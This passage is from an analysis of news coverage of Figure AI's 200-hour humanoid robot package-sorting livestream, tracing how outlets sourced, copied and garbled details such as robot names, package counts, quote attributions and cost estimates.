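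The Financial News was less careful, writing that the video had "effectively proved" that the robot could work like a human. It put the price at tens of millions of won (roughly tens of thousands of US dollars), but Figure has not disclosed a price, according to Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours*.

Neither newspaper identified the commenters or said where they lived. People around the world watched the YouTube stream, so some of the comments may have come from outside South Korea. The coverage is good evidence of what Korean editors thought would matter to their readers, but weaker evidence of how worried Korean warehouse workers were, because neither newspaper appears to have interviewed any.

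The strongest headline was The Financial News' *The unions are all going to be crushed* (2026), published during the contest with Aime. It is in quotation marks, so it is probably another viewer's comment, and the article doesn't mention unions again. The article compares the contest to the fable of the tortoise and the hare, with Aime as the hare. He was ahead, but the robot closed the gap whenever he took a break. The newspaper called this "seamless labor".

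The article appeared at 11:29 a.m. in Seoul, or 7:29 p.m. in California, while the contest was still going on. Its writer had evidently been watching, and reported that Aime took ten-minute breaks and 30 minutes for lunch, while Rose worked through the lunch break. These details support the estimate that Aime needed about 2.55 seconds per package while at the belt, although the writer couldn't yet know how many breaks he would take in total.

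Some coverage also mentioned Korean companies. The Financial News ended its article on the contest by mentioning LG CNS, an LG group IT company that trains robots for logistics work. On 25 May, Asia Business Daily ended its report on the completed run by describing Atlas, a humanoid from the Hyundai group's Boston Dynamics, carrying a 23-kilogram refrigerator.

That last report was also more celebratory than the one ten days earlier. Figure's staff counted down to the 200th hour and opened champagne, and the robot raised both arms before leaving the belt. The newspaper cited unnamed industry experts who now expected humanoids to reach factories and logistics sites sooner than previously thought, but it didn't mention the part-time jobs from its earlier headline again.

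### How the news travelled

Most of the facts in these reports came from Adcock. He announced the run on X, explained why Figure was extending it, gave package counts and posted the contest scores. Three American outlets did much to spread this information. Interesting Engineering relayed many of his statements, Business Insider added outside opinions, and Bloomberg questioned him directly.

Details in later articles often show which of these reports they drew on. A mention of the looped conveyor points to Business Insider, and Adcock's explanation of the raised hand points to Bloomberg. Fox News, Jungco and Humanoid.guide all repeated a count of 28,000 packages at the 24-hour mark, which points to Interesting Engineering. The count was about two hours out of date, and the outlets are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

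Humanoid.guide rewrote reports from several outlets, including Business Insider, Interesting Engineering and Moneycontrol. In its version of the Bloomberg interview, *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*, the site wrote that "the claim matters because it shifts attention from short humanoid demos" to longer work. It used almost the same sentence in its summary of the Interesting Engineering report. The site names its sources, so readers can at least find the original reports.

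Two outlets repeated Figure's claims without attributing them to the company. Bloomberg had attributed to Adcock, the chief executive of the company selling the robots, the statement that robots and humans both take about three seconds per package. The Machine Herald gave three seconds as the average for human sorters and credited The Star, which had only reprinted Bloomberg. Glitchwire stated as fact that there was "no teleoperation, no cloud connection, no human in the loop," although only Figure was in a position to know.

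The many outlets that reported "zero failures" were repeating Adcock's count, not confirming it independently. His count depended on how he defined a failure.

### Mistakes in the copies

News reports named between two and five robots. Benzinga named only Frank and Gary, and Fox News also named Bob. The first Korean report and Jungco named those three and Rose, while The Rundown Robotics named all four and Jim. Heise named only Bob, Jim and Rose. Many of these differences arose because Figure changed the team during the run and the writers watched at different times.

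But three reports on the completed run used only the names from the first day. Noqta, Live in the Future and *Figure AI Robots Achieve Remarkable Endurance Test in Logistics* (Miller, 2026) all credited the 200 hours to Bob, Frank and Gary. None of them mentioned that Frank had left the team on the second day or that Figure had used other robots, both of which matter when judging a claim of zero failures.

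Reports also gave different dates for the start of the broadcast. South Korean reports gave 14 May, which was already the date in Seoul. Noqta also gave 14 May, but it was still early evening on 13 May in Tunisia, so its date must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a report written in Asia or Adcock's post on the second day.

Reports also disagree about whether Figure's headquarters are in San Jose or neighbouring Sunnyvale. Business Insider and Notebookcheck gave San Jose, whereas Bloomberg called the company "Sunnyvale, California-based". An older Associated Press report, O'Brien (2023), *Robot startups see huge market in replacing human workers*, probably explains the discrepancy. A photo caption in it places Figure's test facility in Sunnyvale in October 2023, so if the company later moved, Bloomberg may have reused an old description. The broadcast more likely came from San Jose,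 because the reports that name that city refer specifically to where the robots were working.

Some reports made a more consequential mistake about how long each robot worked. The Asia Business Daily reported that Gary stopped after about 7 hours and 44 minutes and some 10,000 packages, and that Frank then took over. No Figure 03 battery lasts that long. The on-screen clock showed the whole team's running time, and the team had handled roughly 10,000 packages by then. The reporter probably mistook the team's totals when Gary left for Gary's own. The Financial News also reported that Gary worked an eight-hour shift, and the same misunderstanding may have led to the later claim that three robots had worked eight hours each.

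If the two robots were already wearing their tags at that changeover, Figure had added the tags by about 6 p.m. on the first day. That timing would also fit the viewer's cheer for Frank at 10,000 packages, since Frank would have just arrived at the belt.

Package totals went out of date within hours, so they are easy to misuse. The final total was 249,560. A figure of 149,000 would have been correct partway through, although it looks like the final total with one digit wrong. At the average pace, the team would have reached 149,000 after about 119 hours, on the morning of 18 May, and The Rundown Robotics reported more than 140,000 after 110 hours.

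The robots were at Figure's headquarters, but OODA Loop and Live in the Future said they were in a warehouse, and The Asia Business Daily described the broadcast as a test in "an actual industrial environment". The Financial News correctly called the set a "fictional worksite" resembling a Coupang centre. Its English edition also called Aime a "fictional human intern", which is probably a translation problem.

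The attribution of the phrase "science project" changed most in the retelling. Humanoid.guide's summary of Business Insider attributes the phrase to the roboticist Ayanna Howard, and a different remark, made at an event in San Francisco, to Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Market Briefs reported that a "rival exec from Agility Robotics" called the demonstration a science project at that event. It then attributed Howard's point about the narrow task to "another robotics expert", although both remarks were hers.

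Humanoid.guide is also second-hand, but its version is more likely to be right because it names both speakers, quotes each separately, and attributes objections to Howard that fit the phrase. The attribution matters because Howard works for a university, and the same criticism is much easier to dismiss when it comes from a competitor.

Howard had said that robots were still at the science project stage. The Rundown Robotics kept that meaning but attributed the criticism to several people, writing "Robotics experts say". Beeble named no speaker and reversed the meaning, describing robots as moving from a "science project" to "a tangible utility".

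A joke about the contest also changed as news outlets repeated it. Adcock posted that Aime's left forearm was "basically broken", followed by a laughing emoji. ProPakistani reproduced the post and wrote that the arm "felt broken". Live in the Future reported in its headline that the intern "Broke His Forearm" and listed the injury in a table of results. Its article also quotes Adcock's words, which are evidence against the headline, but omits the emoji.

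Live in the Future also reported that the contest came before the long run and that the robots kept sorting for "another week and a half" afterwards. The contest actually took place during the run, which ended less than four days later. The paper wrote that viewers could have seen the robots stumble or reset but that "They didn't", although Adcock had told the audience to expect resets.

### Interviews, viewing and rewriting

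Business Insider and Bloomberg did the clearest original reporting. Business Insider found qualified observers outside Figure and learned that the conveyor was looped, which changes what the package count means. Bloomberg got Adcock to respond to suspicions that the robots were remotely controlled and to give the 90% goal for turning packages, which is still one of the few public details about accuracy in the run.

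According to Market Briefs, a robotics expert quoted by Business Insider guessed that 50,000 of the viewers were Tesla investors checking on the competition, but nobody had measured the audience.

Other outlets reported what they saw on the stream. The Korean newspapers recorded changeovers, comments and Aime's lunch. Notebookcheck noted the number of concurrent viewers and who was on duty. El Output described what the robot did after dropping a box, and TechRadar's writer admitted seeing only part of the eight hours. This was real reporting, and it was easy to do because Figure had put the evidence online. It also led to errors like the one about Gary, when a reporter misunderstood a number on the screen.

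Much of the remaining coverage shows no sign of either interviews or independent viewing. Fox News reached a large audience with an article that quotes no one it interviewed. A local news site in north Georgia carried the same text under the title *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* (2026). On 24 May, three days after the broadcast had ended, the site still presented the 24-hour mark as the latest news. Human Progress reprinted a passage from Interesting Engineering with credit, which left less room for error.

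Despite its mistakes, Live in the Future attempted something new by comparing the costs of robots and human workers. It assumed that each robot lasts three years and costs $100,000, which is a guess, and arrived at 1.07 cents per package for the three robots against 1.63 cents for human workers. The article says it includes benefits in the cost of labour, at $22.59 an hour, but its total for 200 hours matches the basic wage of $17.38. Correcting this would raise the human cost to about 2.1 cents per package and widen the robots' advantage.

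On the other hand, the calculation doesn't include anyone to pick up fallen packages or correct sideways labels. If the robots needed one person standing by at the same $22.59 an hour, that person's wages alone would add about 1.8 cents per package, and the robots would cost more than the people they replaced. A reporter might have found out whether they needed someone by visiting Figure's headquarters and looking at what the camera didn't show, but none of these reports describes such a visit.
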